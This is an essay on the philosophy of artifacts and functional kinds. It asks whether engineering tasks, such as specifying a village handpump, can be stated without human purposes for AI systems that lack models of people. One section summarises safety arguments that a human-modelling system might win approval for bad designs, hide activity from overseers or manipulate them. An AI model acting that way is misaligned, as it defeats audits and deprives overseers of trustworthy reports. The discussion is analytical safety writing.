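# Artifact and functional kinds in task specifications: can engineering tasks be stated without human purposes?

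## Why purpose words matter for an AI system without a model of people

In philosophy, an artifact is an object that somebody intentionally made or modified for some purpose. Hammers, coats and water pumps are artifacts, while salamanders and stars are not. People mostly sort artifacts by their use, and requests to engineers are worded the same way. A client asks for a tool, a medicine or a working device, and wants no damage and little waste. "Tool", "medicine", "working", "damage" and "waste" are purpose words, because whether they apply to a thing depends on what people want or use things for. A chemist could identify every molecule in a bottle and not know, from that alone, whether the bottle held a medicine.

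A village might need a hand pump that supplies enough safe water from its well without waste or damage to the well. A human engineer fills in the gaps in this specification almost without noticing, because she has a fair idea of how much water a household uses and who will work the handle. A machine with a model of physics but none of people could not work out how much water is "enough". Its builders could try to replace such words with quantities, such as litres per hour, metres of lift and the bore of a pipe. Philosophers have long argued about a closely related question, whether what a thing is for comes down to physical facts about it. The answer matters in practice to researchers in AI safety. Some of them have proposed building very capable AI systems that work in a narrow technical field and have no model of human beings, and such a system could take on only tasks that can be stated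 in terms it has.

### Artifacts, functional kinds and physical specifications

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact* sets out the three conditions in the usual definition of an artifact, with examples of what each excludes. Somebody must produce the object intentionally, which excludes the shavings that fall from a woodcarver's knife. The maker must modify some material, which excludes a stick that you pick up and throw for a dog. The maker must also have a further purpose, which excludes the scraps of a page that you tear up for no particular reason before throwing it away.

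None of these conditions has a sharp edge. People who walk every day from the kitchen to the vegetable garden wear a path, and it may match in every physical detail a path that somebody trod on purpose. A stone that serves as a hammer gets rounder with use, and nobody could name the blow that made it a modified object. The anthropologist Dan Sperber concludes from continua like these that the social sciences can do without the term. Others have answered by sorting more finely. For the philosopher Randall Dipert, an *instrument* is a natural object that somebody uses unmodified, such as a stone for hammering. A *tool* is an instrument that somebody has intentionally modified, such as the same stone after shaping and polishing. An *artifact* is a tool that its maker also means others to recognise as a tool, such as a claw hammer of standard pattern. (The usual sense of "artifact" takes in Dipert's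 tools as well.)

The philosopher Risto Hilpinen uses the word *residue* for the modified but unintended by-products of making something. Sawdust is the stock example, and his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Artifact* (1999), adds a tailor's scraps of cloth and the rock removed from a railway tunnel. A chair leg and the sawdust from cutting it are the same wood and come off the same saw, and only the carpenter's intention puts them in different classes. If the carpenter had wanted sawdust, perhaps for smoking fish, the sawdust would be the artifact and the leg would be the residue, even though the wood would be the same. There is still no consensus on how to make the definition of an artifact exact, as Güngör notes in *Artifact Concept Pluralism* (2023), but cases like the sawdust don't depend on those details.

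A functional kind is a category defined by what its members do or are for, regardless of their material. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* uses mousetraps as an example. One mousetrap is a spring and a bar on a wooden platform, another is a sheet of glue, and another is a box. All they have in common is that they catch or kill mice. A diamond, by contrast, is a carbon crystal with a particular lattice, so a cubic zirconia that was just as hard and clear would still not be a diamond.

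The phrase "do or are for" covers two ideas. In *Functionalism, Pluralities, and Groups*, Pagano (2023) says that a thing belongs to a functional kind because of what it does within the system around it, and he understands what it does in terms of causes and effects. Most philosophers who write on artifacts, as Pagano acknowledges, instead mean the purposes that makers give their products. The two readings agree for a working thermostat. A thermostat that has stopped measuring temperature is a bad thermostat, but we can call it bad only if it still ought to be doing something.

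Artifacts and functional kinds overlap, but they are not the same. A pebble holding down a pile of letters belongs to the functional kind *paperweight*, though it is not an artifact. Etchings and woodcuts are artifacts that differ in how the printmaker made them, but either can serve the same purpose when hung on a wall.

A physical specification describes a required object or result using only measurable quantities, shapes, materials and test conditions. For example, office paper is specified as 210 by 297 millimetres and 80 grams per square metre, and someone can cut it to that size without knowing what writing is.

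### The 2019 proposal to do without human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) is the clearest statement of the idea of keeping people out of an AI system's knowledge. A human model, in the broad sense, is any explicit or implicit representation of human preferences, judgement or behaviour inside an AI system. Much safety research relies on such models. Since human values are hard to write down, the usual plan is for the system to learn them from what people say, choose or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant asked for more work on systems that are safe and useful without any human model. A system of this kind, meant for a limited technical domain, can be called a restricted system.

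Their main reason concerns audits. Suppose engineers want an advanced AI system to design the mass transit of a new city. They test it on data about invented cities, then on data about stranger invented cities, and each time the designs look sensible and come with persuasive supporting figures. How much this should reassure them depends on how easily a bad design can look good. As an illustration, assume that half of the designs the system might produce are good and that every good design passes inspection. If one in ten bad designs also passes, a design that passes has about a 91 per cent chance of being good. If nine in ten bad designs pass, that chance falls to about 53 per cent, and the engineers learn almost nothing from the inspection.

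A system that models human judgement and aims at approval can win approval for bad designs, even without intending to deceive. It searches for designs that people will approve of, and where a bad design that looks good is easier to produce than a good one, the search will tend to end there. Kumar and Garrabrant compare it with a pupil who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. They argue that a human model raises the mutual information between the system's output and the audit, meaning that each becomes more predictable from the other, so the audit loses its independence. They concede that leaving out human models does not remove the problem altogether, because engineers who reject a design, debug the system and try again are also slowly selecting for designs that get past them. But this selection happens only once per round of debugging, while a system with a human model selects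 for approval all the time.

The other main reason is harm from bugs. A first advanced system will probably differ somewhat from what its builders intended, and Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a faulty system does more harm when its knowledge is about people. In their toy example, the objective has the wrong sign. A solver of abstract puzzles that minimises where it should maximise is only a nuisance, but a system that encodes human preferences would pursue what people most want to avoid. OpenAI had a small accident of this type later in 2019, while tuning its language model GPT-2 to human ratings. A bug flipped the sign of the reward, and the model learned to write, in fluent English, the material that raters were told to mark lowest.

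Manipulation is another risk of the same kind. Hiding activity from overseers, or persuading them to allow it, is much easier with a good psychological model of them, and a design that models people accurately would need little change to use that model against them. An outsider who wants leverage over a system that cares about human values can also threaten those values. Two further worries matter less to the argument: that a detailed model of a person might itself be capable of suffering, and that it might act as an agent in its own right. The authors think human models make unwanted agents only slightly more likely.

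Kumar and Garrabrant say that these arguments are not meant to be decisive, and no experiment supports them. The argument about audits needs the fewest assumptions, since it applies to any designer who can learn what the inspector looks at. Its drawback is that a useful task must already be in a form independent of people when it reaches the system. Kumar and Garrabrant, and later their critics, press hardest the objection that too little useful work may survive this conversion.

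The field has since moved in the opposite direction. In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant compared training in computer-generated virtual worlds with training on human text and video, and recommended the virtual worlds as much less likely to produce human models. The leading general-purpose systems of 2025 and 2026 learn from human writing on an enormous scale, and their developers then adjust them, in part, using human judgements of their answers. Such a system can easily interpret "enough safe water for a village" because it has learned from countless pages about villages, thirst and dirty wells, which is the knowledge the proposal meant to leave out. Some narrow scientific software does resemble the restricted system. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, works from the sequence of a protein's building blocks and needs no information about what anybody wants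 the protein for, although the people who chose the problem did have uses in mind. Few leading developers favour the proposal as a plan for general-purpose AI, but it is still open as a design for special-purpose systems.

### The hope of a shared vocabulary

Translating a task out of purpose words may be easier than it looks. Some researchers hope that many concepts are natural abstractions, which many different learning systems would arrive at from the same environment. If *pressure* and *rigid rod* are natural abstractions, an engineer can use them in a task and expect a system that has never met a human being to understand them as she does. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah, a safety researcher, has a related expectation. He thinks that AI systems will probably become easier to understand as they grow more powerful, because they will use features that humans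 also tend to use. His forecast is about features in general, however, and artifacts look like the first place where it would fail.

An example from the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why purpose words matter. Someone who understands stop signs makes one by painting an octagonal piece of metal red with the word STOP in white, in a country with the right traffic laws. If a cosmic ray struck a sheet of scrap metal in a swamp and happened to leave it red with white lettering, on Baker's view it would not be a stop sign, because nobody intended to make one. If she is right, two plates could have the same physical properties even though only one is a stop sign, and a system that studied only the plates could not tell which one it was.

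Amie Thomasson's account ties artifact kinds even more closely to people. She holds that a thing belongs to an artifact kind only if its maker intended to make a thing of that kind, largely succeeded, and had an idea of the kind that largely matched that of earlier makers. That idea often includes rules for how people should treat the thing. For example, sponges and paper towels both wipe up spills, but people rinse sponges and throw paper towels away, and measuring their absorbency would not reveal this custom.

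Crawford Elder disagrees with both. He holds that floor lamps form a kind in the same way as cats' whiskers do: a shape, a function and a usual placement occur together because some process keeps copying things that work. Such kinds exist to be discovered and do not depend on any one craftsman's will. He accepts that neckties are not such a kind, because they lack a proper function. Elder's view supports the hope of convergence better, but only partly. Lamps get copied through households that want light in the evening, so a system that traced the copying would be learning about those households. Even if artifact kinds are independent of minds in Elder's sense, a system may be able to learn them only by learning about people.

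### Three questions about one pump

"Stating a task without human purposes" can mean that the written task contains no purpose words, that the system solves it without representing anybody's purposes, or that people have already translated all the purposes into other terms. Any one of these can be true when the other two are false, as the example of a real village pump shows.

The India Mark II is a lever-operated handpump with over five million units in distribution. The task of building one can probably be stated without mentioning human purposes. UNICEF's *Handpump,SDWP India MKII,Variant 1,Norm*, an entry in the agency's supply catalogue, lists parts including ten connecting rods and ten riser pipes, all 3 metres long. The rods are electro-galvanised mild steel, 12 millimetres thick with M12 threads at the ends, and the pipes are galvanised, with a nominal diameter of 32 millimetres.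 A workshop could make all of these parts without knowing anything about the people who will use the pump. Performance can be specified in numbers just as easily. Engineering for Change's *India Mark II Handpump* (2015) gives a cylinder diameter of 63.5 millimetres, a maximum stroke of 125 millimetres and, for an input of about 75 watts, a discharge of 1.8 cubic metres an hour at 10 metres of lift, falling to 0.8 at 30 metres.

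The specification still depends on a human purpose, however. The same page gives the population served as 300 people, with a consumption of 15 to 20 litres each. If that means litres per day, as it presumably does, the village needs 4,500 to 6,000 litres daily. The pump can raise that much from 30 metres in five and a half to seven and a half hours of steady work, or from 10 metres in about three hours. The input figure also has a human source, since 75 watts is roughly the power a person can sustain when working a pump handle. The output and input figures are both physical quantities, but their sizes depend on how much water the villagers need and how hard they can pump. An engineer would have to specify a different machine for a town of 30,000, even if the rock and water were the same.

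A purpose can therefore select a specification without appearing in it. It also determines which properties are included in the description. Hilpinen calls the properties that bear on an object's purpose its *significant* properties. A hammer's weight is one of them, and its colour usually is not. Someone who reads only the finished list sees the weight but cannot tell why the colour is missing.

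Whether the system can do its work without representing purposes depends on what happens inside it, and the wording of the task does not settle this. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles reveal a little about the people who set them. A capable system given only the pump's figures might well infer a user who can produce 75 watts and has a hand to work a lever, and a language model would quite possibly recognise the India Mark II from its cylinder. Conversely, a simple program that searches for the best cylinder diameter may contain a variable named "village demand" with the value 6,000 and represent nothing about villages.

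The people who translate human purposes into a specification have to know about the 300 people and the 15 litres before they can write down a discharge, and they also have to think of conditions that nobody mentioned. For example, galvanised pipe is a clear specification, but the pipe corrodes in water with a pH below 6.5. According to Engineering for Change, installers still use it in such water because steel or plastic substitutes are hard to make and supply, and this is a pump that its developers have been testing in the field since 1976. Translators would have much less information about a device with no such history, and they might be tempted to let a language model draft the specification. Kumar and Garrabrant's scheme rules that out, because it requires people to do the conversion either alone or with systems that do not model humans. The restriction is severe, but it follows from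 their worry about audits. A system that models people may produce a specification that only looks right to the people who check it, and a system without such a model would then carry it out exactly as written.

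## Finding the words in a task statement that depend on human purposes

To translate a task out of human terms, we first have to find the words that depend on human purposes. Suppose the village asks the engineer: "Design a reliable pump that supplies the village with clean water, without damaging the well and with little waste." Some purpose words are easy to spot, such as "clean", which is clearly not a term of physics. Others, such as "well", are harder to spot because they look like plain descriptions of something in the ground. Four tests help to find these words, and a reader can try them on almost any noun or adjective.

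### Four tests

The duplicate test is to imagine an exact physical copy of a thing that came about in some other way, and decide whether the word still applies. Baker says that it does not for the stop sign made by a cosmic ray. Any copy of a kilogram of iron, by contrast, has the same mass wherever it came from. Güngör excludes a village formed by a freak of nature from the artifacts because it has no causal link to human culture. An engineer has less reason to care about origins. If a copy of an India Mark II formed by chance, people could bolt it to a well and drink from it, and they would surely call it a pump. So a "no" on this test means that the word depends partly on the thing's history, but that history may not matter to the client.

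The changed-interest test keeps the object the same and changes what people want. The carpenter's sawdust stops being waste as soon as he wants it for smoking fish. Warfarin went on sale in 1948 as a rat poison, and within a decade doctors were prescribing the same molecule to prevent blood clots. The meaning of the word must stay fixed while the interests change. If people lost all interest in electricity, they might stop using the word "conductor" in its electrical sense, but copper would still satisfy today's definition. The sawdust, however, stops being waste in today's sense of "waste".

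In the failure test, you ask whether a thing can be broken and still belong to the category. A pump that no longer lifts water is still a pump, but a broken one. A mass cannot fail, because there is nothing it ought to do. Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, counts a failure as a malfunction only if the intended function is physically possible and a competent operator is using the thing in the conditions its makers designed it for. A car with an empty tank has not malfunctioned, and neither has a computer that a two-year-old cannot operate. By the same reasoning, a handpump that brings up nothing from a dry well may have nothing wrong with it.

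Baker also points out that the laws of physics apply equally to machines that work and machines that don't. A system given only those laws could predict everything a worn-out pump would do, but would have no basis for classing it as faulty. She accepts that there is no sharp line between a broken hammer and something that is no longer a hammer, which makes it harder to count the pumps in a district.

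The variety test checks whether all members of a kind share a physical property that other things lack. Electrical conductors share low resistivity. Clocks have no such property, because a clock, as Baker notes, is whatever has the function of telling the time, regardless of its material. Pumps vary almost as much. A handpump lifts water with a piston, an Archimedes' screw with a turning helix, and an airlift pump with bubbles and no moving parts in the well. All three move fluid, but a broken pump does not, so even this effect is not common to all pumps.

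| Word | Does a copy with another origin still belong? | Does the label change if only people's wants change? | Can a broken one still belong? | Do all members share a distinguishing physical property? | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mass | yes | no | no, nothing to break | yes | physical |
| electrical conductor | yes | no, at a fixed threshold | no | yes, low resistivity | physical |
| pump | disputed | no, if the maker's aim stays the same | yes | no | role |
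| tool | disputed | no, if the maker's aim stays the same | yes | no | role |
| working pump | disputed | yes, if people need more water | no, by definition | no | role and valuation |
| damage | not always | yes | does not apply | no | valuation |
| waste | not always | yes | does not apply | no | valuation |
| medicine | disputed | yes | yes, a spoiled batch | no | role and valuation |

An example explains the entry for damage under the duplicate test, which may look odd. Drillers cut slots in the lining of a well to let water in. If a loose pump rod tore an identical slot in the same place, that slot would be damage. To tell the two apart, an inspector would have to know how the slot was made, or at least what the owner wanted.

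No single column sorts all eight words, but the columns together suggest three grades. "Mass" and "conductor" are physical words, which someone with the right instruments can apply. "Pump" and "tool" are role words, which describe what a thing does, or is supposed to do, in a larger arrangement. (Philosophers disagree about whether intentions, history or present effects fix the role.) "Damage" and "waste" contain a valuation, so you cannot apply them without knowing which outcomes somebody prefers. "Medicine" and "working pump" combine a role with a valuation, since "working" means working well enough for somebody.

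A word's grade roughly indicates how much work it will take to translate. Physical words can stay as they are. For a role word, the engineer has to describe the arrangement around the thing, and for a valuation, she has to find out what somebody prefers. She should grade each word as it is used in the sentence, because the same word can have different grades in different sentences. For example, an electrician still calls the wire inside a cable a "conductor" when it is broken, so in his usage "conductor" is a role word.

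### "Value-laden", "mind-dependent" and "interest-relative"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI alignment, uses the term "value-laden" for words that contain valuations of the harder kind. A category is value-laden if an agent could not reliably apply it without a great deal of complicated information about human goals. His example is an AI system that has to cure cancer without important side effects. If the cure raises the patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5 per cent, that is probably unimportant. If it raises serotonin by 5 per cent and the patient's emotional state changes significantly, most people would call that important. A very good model of human biology would predict both changes but would not mark which one matters.

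Yudkowsky starts from Hume's claim that goals do not follow from facts. There are endlessly many possible sets of goals, and each makes different variables important, so somebody has to tell the system which set is the human one. That description will be long because human goals are complicated, even if the system already has concepts for thyroids and serotonin. People underestimate its length because they have built-in machinery for judging what is important, which makes "important" feel like a simple idea.

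Training examples may not adequately convey the purpose behind a category. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who train a system on the category "person" and never think to include a cryonically suspended brain, frozen in the hope of later revival. By many simple measures, such a brain is more like a rock than a living woman. But anyone who wants to protect sapient life would want the system to treat it as a person until proven otherwise, and none of the training examples includes the reason.

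The fact that a concept is complicated now seems weaker evidence than it once did that the concept is hard for a machine to learn. Current language models apply "poison" and "important side effect" sensibly in most ordinary cases. But they learned to do so from human writing, which a restricted system has to work without, so Yudkowsky's definition still holds.

"Mind-dependent" concerns what has to exist, whereas "value-laden" concerns what a system has to know. Baker calls a related kind of concept *intention-dependent*, meaning that it could not apply to anything in a world without beliefs, desires or intentions. Being in debt and being a driver's licence are examples, and she holds that all artifacts fall under such concepts. But dependence on minds comes in degrees. In *Three Kinds of Social Kinds*, Khalidi (2015) observes that a recession can exist even if nobody has an attitude towards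 recessions. Money requires attitudes towards money in general, though not towards each coin, and a prime minister requires attitudes towards the particular person as well.

A recession is mind-dependent but barely value-laden. It could not happen without minds, yet a short program can detect one from national output figures if its users accept the rule of thumb of two successive quarterly falls. Something can also be made by people without depending on minds. Trager's *Mind-Independence, Real Natural Kinds, and Unification Principles* uses Khalidi's example of einsteinium, element 99, which is known only from human production. An atom with 99 protons would be einsteinium wherever it came from, so by the duplicate test it is mind-independent, like mass.

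A category is interest-relative if its boundary would move when people's interests changed but the objects stayed the same. "Bestseller" is an example, since a novel stops being a bestseller when readers turn to something else, even though its text stays the same. But a bookshop can identify a bestseller from its sales records without knowing why people read. "Bestseller" is therefore mind-dependent and interest-relative, but hardly value-laden. "Waste" is mind-dependent, interest-relative and value-laden, at least in a request like the village's.

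### Marking up the village's request

Here is the sentence with the purpose words in italics: "Design a *reliable* *pump* that *supplies* the *village* with *clean* water, without *damaging* the *well* and with *little* *waste*." Apart from the instruction to design something, the only content word left is "water".

"Pump", "supplies", "village" and "well" are role words. A well that has run dry is still a well, but a sinkhole of the same shape is not one unless somebody puts it to use. "Village" is a harder case because, as Güngör points out, people can build shelters close together and end up with a village without any of them intending to create one. A village depends on minds but need not have been designed, so an engineer cannot look up its intended function. When specifying the pump, she can replace "village" with a place on a map and a daily volume of water. "Supplies" is easy to overlook,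 but it implies that water is available at the hours when people come for it. A machine that delivered the whole day's volume at three in the morning would hardly satisfy the request.

The other five words involve value judgments. How reliable the pump has to be depends on what happens when it stops, and a three-day repair is much worse if the next source of water is an hour's walk away. People are content to drink water full of dissolved minerals, so "clean" does not mean chemically pure. Its meaning also depends on who drinks the water, because nitrate at a level harmless to adults can make a bottle-fed baby dangerously ill. "Damaging" raises the problem of the slot in the lining, and "little" sets a limit without giving a number.

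To call something "waste", somebody has to decide whose use counts. Hilpinen's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry extends residue even to the things animals make, where it is whatever is not useful to the animal. Water that splashes off the concrete around the pump may be useless to the household with the bucket but useful to the neighbour's goats.

Marking these words also raises the question of who can correct whom about them. Thomasson (2003) argues that people have privileged knowledge of the artifact kinds they make, which protects them from some errors. Pump makers, for example, could hardly be wrong about what a pump is, though a whole society could be wrong about the nature of gold. The villagers have similar authority over "little waste", since a hydrologist cannot correct them about how much they mind spillage. They have less authority over "clean". They decide that they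 do not want to fall ill, but they can be wrong about which water will make them ill, since clear water can carry cholera. The engineer therefore has to learn the aim from the villagers and use laboratory tests to find out which water meets it.

The tests work only on words that are present, and the village's sentence contains no word for quantity, such as "enough". A pump that delivered one clean glass a day would arguably satisfy it as written. The request also doesn't mention the price of the pump, spare parts, or whether a ten-year-old can work the handle. An engineer who translated the nine italicised words perfectly would still need to ask about these.

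### The objection that every category depends on interests

A critic could reply that the sorting rests on a false contrast, because people's interests lie behind every category, including those of physics. Much recent philosophy of science agrees. In *Natural Categories and Human Kinds*, Khalidi imagines an observer who watches a collection of individuals, each with its own dimensions, trajectory and causal powers, and eventually settles on a way to group them. An observer with other concerns might well have grouped them differently. John Dupré thinks the world contains many real divisions that cut across each other, so a botanist and a cook can classify onions differently and both be right.

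Thomas Reydon has called the general trend an "epistemological turn". Philosophers used to require that a natural kind exist independently of human interests and practices. On the newer approach, as Reydon describes it (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), a kind must be useful for human inference and explanation and correspond in some way to the state of affairs in nature. Brigandt goes further in *How to Philosophically Tackle Kinds without Talking About ‘Natural Kinds’*. He argues that human aims, including ethical and political ones, determine both which kinds are relevant and where their boundaries run. His examples include species, race and psychiatric diagnoses. He would like philosophers to give up the term "natural kind".

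Much of this is right, even for "conductor". Copper has a resistivity of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ ohm metres and glass at least 10¹⁰, so almost any threshold will separate them. Drinking water lies in between, at very roughly 20 to 2,000. An electrician choosing material for a cable would reject it as too poor a conductor, but someone assessing the danger of a hairdryer falling into a bath would count it as a conductor. The edge of the category depends on what people are worried about, as Brigandt would expect.

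However, "conductor" depends on human interests only when people choose the category and its threshold. Once an engineer writes down a threshold and a test temperature, a measurement settles every case, including materials that nobody has made yet, and no later change in what people want will alter the readings. "Waste" also depends on human interests each time somebody applies the word. Suppose the engineer defines waste as any water that misses the bucket. This works until a family plants beans beside the pump, and then the same water on the same patch of ground is irrigation. She can revise the definition, but only by finding out about the beans and whether the family cares about them.

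Khalidi accepts that interests play a part in classification, but *Natural kinds as nodes in causal networks* (Khalidi, 2018) still distinguishes natural kinds from some purely conventional social categories. It describes natural kinds as clusters in which core causal properties give rise to derivative ones, a structure that those social categories lack. Metallic conductors fit this description. The mobile electrons that carry the current also carry heat and give the metal its shine, so someone who knows that a lump is a metallic conductor can predict several other things about it. Knowing only that it is waste would let them predict almost nothing except that nobody wants it.

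Laura Franklin-Hall proposes a criterion even closer to what a restricted system needs. She takes natural kinds to be the categories that a wide range of inquirers, with aims and abilities unlike ours, would also pick out. Brigandt finds this way of handling aims unacceptable. Her criterion is still a helpful standard for translating a task, since "conductor" has a fair chance of meeting it, while even two households on the same street can disagree about what counts as "waste".

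### Whether people treat artifact categories as stable kinds

The tests assume that speakers broadly agree about which things are pumps. The psychologists Steven Sloman and Barbara Malt doubt that people use artifact words so consistently. Their critical review, *Artifacts Are Not Ascribed Essences, nor Are They Treated as Belonging to Kinds* (2003), compares three theories with the experimental evidence. One theory holds that people classify an artifact by its intended function, and another that they classify it by the kind of thing its maker meant to produce. The third, minimalism, relies on people's beliefs about causal laws instead of hidden essences. They conclude that all three theories wrongly assume that people treat artifacts as members of stable, fixed kinds. In their view, how people group artifacts depends on what they are doing at the time, such as naming an object or predicting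 how it will behave.

An experiment that Malt, Sloman and colleagues published in 1999 shows why they think so. Speakers of English, Chinese and Spanish named 60 ordinary containers and also sorted them by similarity. English speakers usually called 19 of them "jar" and 16 "bottle", while Chinese speakers had one word that covered 40. Yet the three groups largely agreed about which containers were alike. They evidently noticed much the same features, even though they grouped the containers differently when naming them. Later work by Malt and Sloman, which Güngör cites, found that shape, function and the maker's intended category all influence how people classify an artifact.

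There is also evidence that people treat some artifact categories as more than convenient labels. *Constitutive and Contingent Kinds* reports five experiments with American adults that support a distinction between two types of category. Categories like "car" and "dog" group things by the form that makes them things at all, instead of mere stuff, while categories like "lawyer" and "diabetic" group things by something else that is true of them. A lawyer who retires is still the same person, but shredding a car destroys it and leaves only scrap.

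This does not refute Sloman and Malt, because a car could be a car for as long as it exists even if languages disagree about where cars end and vans begin. But it suggests that there are two sorts of role words. "Pump" is probably like "car" and applies to an object for as long as the object exists. "Backup" and "main supply" are like "lawyer", since the village could swap the roles of the two pumps next year without altering either pump.

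Güngör thinks philosophers have failed to agree on a definition of "artifact" because they assume there can be only one. Biologists use several concepts of species, each of which leaves something out, and Güngör's *artifact concept pluralism* likewise proposes at least four concepts of artifact. The morphological concept groups things by shape and suits archaeologists, who may record an object as "flat-bodied-with-protruding-legs" without mentioning a function. The purely intentional concept groups things by what the maker meant to produce, which helps with works of art. The intentionalist functional concept groups them by what the maker meant them to do, and it suits engineering and everyday speech. The residual concept covers by-products such as sawdust.

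Güngör defends having four flawed concepts instead of one by arguing that a unified account is possible only with arbitrary restrictions on what it covers. Güngör also denies that the four merely list the ways people use a word, because sawdust and aeroplanes differ in how they came about, whatever anyone calls them. This defence is fair, but the engineer still has to work out which concept her client has in mind. UNICEF's catalogue entry describes the India Mark II by its rods and pipes, so a machine that raised the same water by another mechanism would not be an India Mark II. The villagers would probably accept that machine, and they might even be happy with a pipe from a spring uphill, which nobody would call a pump.

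## Deciding what fixes an artifact's function, and whether it reduces to physics

If the villagers would accept a pipe from a spring, the engineer might specify only the function, bringing them water, instead of asking for a pump. But a machine has many effects besides the one it is for. An India Mark II hand pump also squeaks, shades a patch of concrete and gives people somewhere to meet while they queue. Philosophers disagree about what makes supplying water its function and the rest side effects.

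Their theories differ mostly in how much they make function depend on human intentions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy orders them by that difference. The choice of theory matters to the engineer because it determines what a full statement of the pump's function would include. The statement might describe, for example, a system around the pump, a history of earlier pumps, or what somebody wanted.

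### Systems and histories

In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to some capacity of a larger system. Somebody picks a system and one of its capacities, then explains the capacity by what the parts do. For a handpump in a well, the capacity might be delivering water at the surface. The rods carry the handle's movement down to the piston, the piston lifts the water above it, and a valve at the bottom stops the water from running back. Functions in this sense, called causal-role functions, are easy to put into a specification. The engineer states where the system ends, which capacity it must have and what each part must contribute.

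Human interests come in when somebody picks which capacity to analyze. The pump also has a capacity to wake people, and a dry bearing contributes to it by squeaking. Relative to that capacity, squeaking is the bearing's function, and physics gives no reason to analyze the pump's capacity to fill a bucket instead. This need not be a problem for the builders of a restricted system, since people could pick the capacity before the system receives the task.

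Failure is a bigger problem for Cummins's analysis. A piston with a torn seal lifts no water, so it contributes nothing to the chosen capacity and has no water-lifting function to fail to perform. The engineer can set a minimum contribution and reject any piston that falls short, but that minimum comes from her, not from the analysis.

Theories based on history handle failure much better. Ruth Millikan defines a thing's *direct proper function* as the effect of earlier things of its kind that explains why the kind kept being copied. People kept building cars because earlier cars got them from place to place. A car is therefore supposed to transport people even when it can't, so a car that won't start is malfunctioning.

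To specify a pump this way, the engineer would have to find out why people kept making pumps of that type. The India Mark II has plenty of history for her to study, but people copy designs for mixed reasons. *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program* (Vaesen, 2011) describes how the American engineer William Sellers simplified the British standard screw in 1864 by changing the thread angle from 55 to 60 degrees and flattening the thread's rounded tip. His screw became the American standard because it was easier to manufacture, although it held things together no better than the old one.

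A defender of Millikan could answer that ease of manufacture explains why factories chose this screw over its rival, while holding things together explains why they made screws at all. This answer is fair, but it assumes that both screws belong to one type. *Toward a Realizable-Centered Approach to Artifacts in Applied Ontology* (Toyoshima, Barton and Koslicki, 2026) counts this as a drawback, because we must sort artifacts into types before we can use the theory to identify their functions.

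Sometimes an artifact's history contains no success at all. Juvshik's *Function Essentialism about Artifacts* repeats Beth Preston's example of the beaked masks that seventeenth-century doctors wore against the plague, on the theory that foul air spread the disease. The theory was wrong and the masks were useless, yet makers went on producing them well into the nineteenth century. Preston calls the masks' supposed function a *phantom function*. The makers' belief in the masks explains why they kept copying them, since no mask ever protected anyone in the way they supposed. An engineer who inferred a product's function from its history could put the same sort of mistake into her specification.

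A new invention has no history that could fix its function. Millikan instead gives it a *derived* proper function, which comes from whatever produced it. If a chameleon turns a shade of brown that no chameleon has shown before, the shade still has the function of camouflage, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the chameleon to its surroundings. Millikan treats intentions as mechanisms of this sort, whose function is to bring about what is intended. A new can opener therefore has the function of opening cans, even if it has never managed to open one.

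Preston rejects this addition because it makes human intention a source of functions again. She combines direct proper functions with Cummins's causal roles. A plate's proper function is to serve food, since that is why people keep making plates, but a plate can also have the causal role of catching drips under a potted plant. In her view, people's purposes arise from the same process of copying, because nobody could intend to use a plate as a pot saucer in a culture without plates and potted plants. Crawford Elder agrees that the history of copying shapes what a craftsman intends. They may be right that copying explains people's purposes, but, as with Elder's floor lamps, a system could hardly trace the copying without learning about people.

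### Makers' intentions and users' plans

Karen Neander thinks history fixes the functions of living things but plays no part in the functions of artifacts. Birds' wings acquired their function through ages of natural selection, whereas a hammer acquires its function as soon as its designer, believing or hoping that it will deliver a hard blow, selects it for that purpose. The heel of a shoe acquires the same function when somebody picks it to knock in a nail. John Searle also derives the functions of artifacts from human agents, and he identifies a special class, *status functions*, which have little to do with physical structure. Money, for example, has taken forms from gold ingots to bitcoin, and it works because people collectively accept it as money. On Baker's more restrictive view, the intentions of an artifact's designer or producer determine its proper function.

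On these theories, the specification would have to start with what somebody wants. The engineer needs to know this anyway, but it gives her little to build from on its own. If believing or hoping is enough to fix a function, a designer could give a pump the function of removing cholera from the water just by hoping that it will. Juvshik makes a related point about kinds, using an example from the psychologist Paul Bloom. Someone doesn't make a chair by pushing dirt into a little pile and announcing that it is one.

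Theories based on intention also have trouble separating what a thing is for from what people use it for, because both involve intentions. Baker can separate them by giving the maker priority over the user. On Neander's account, it is less clear why a hammer's function should be more proper than the heel's new one.

A physical specification alone cannot settle whether an object has a status function. If the village sold metal tokens for water, nobody could distinguish valid tokens from perfect forgeries by measuring them. A specification could give the diameter and alloy, and a machine could make tokens to that standard, but whether a particular disc entitled its holder to a bucket of water would depend on what the villagers had agreed.

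Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas keep intentions in their theory but require evidence to back them. Houkes and Vermaas (2009), in *Produced to Use*, start from the *use plan*, the sequence of actions by which a designer means users to reach a goal with an artifact. To make coffee, for example, you put water in the pot, fill the filter with grounds and so on. Their ICE theory (for intention, causal role and evolution) then says when a person may justifiably ascribe a function to an object. The person has to meet these conditions:

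- *Intention:* the person believes that the object has a certain capacity, and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of that capacity.
- *Causal role:* the person can justify both beliefs from some body of knowledge, such as a test or an engineering calculation.
- *Evolution:* the person has passed on the plan and these beliefs to others, or has received the plan together with testimony that its designer holds the beliefs.

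A car's capacity to carry people meets these conditions, but its capacity to make noise does not, because no plan for using a car depends on the noise. Use is *proper* if it follows a plan that society has accepted, usually because recognised designers drew it up. Houkes and Vermaas explain malfunction, roughly, by saying that proper use is not always effective.

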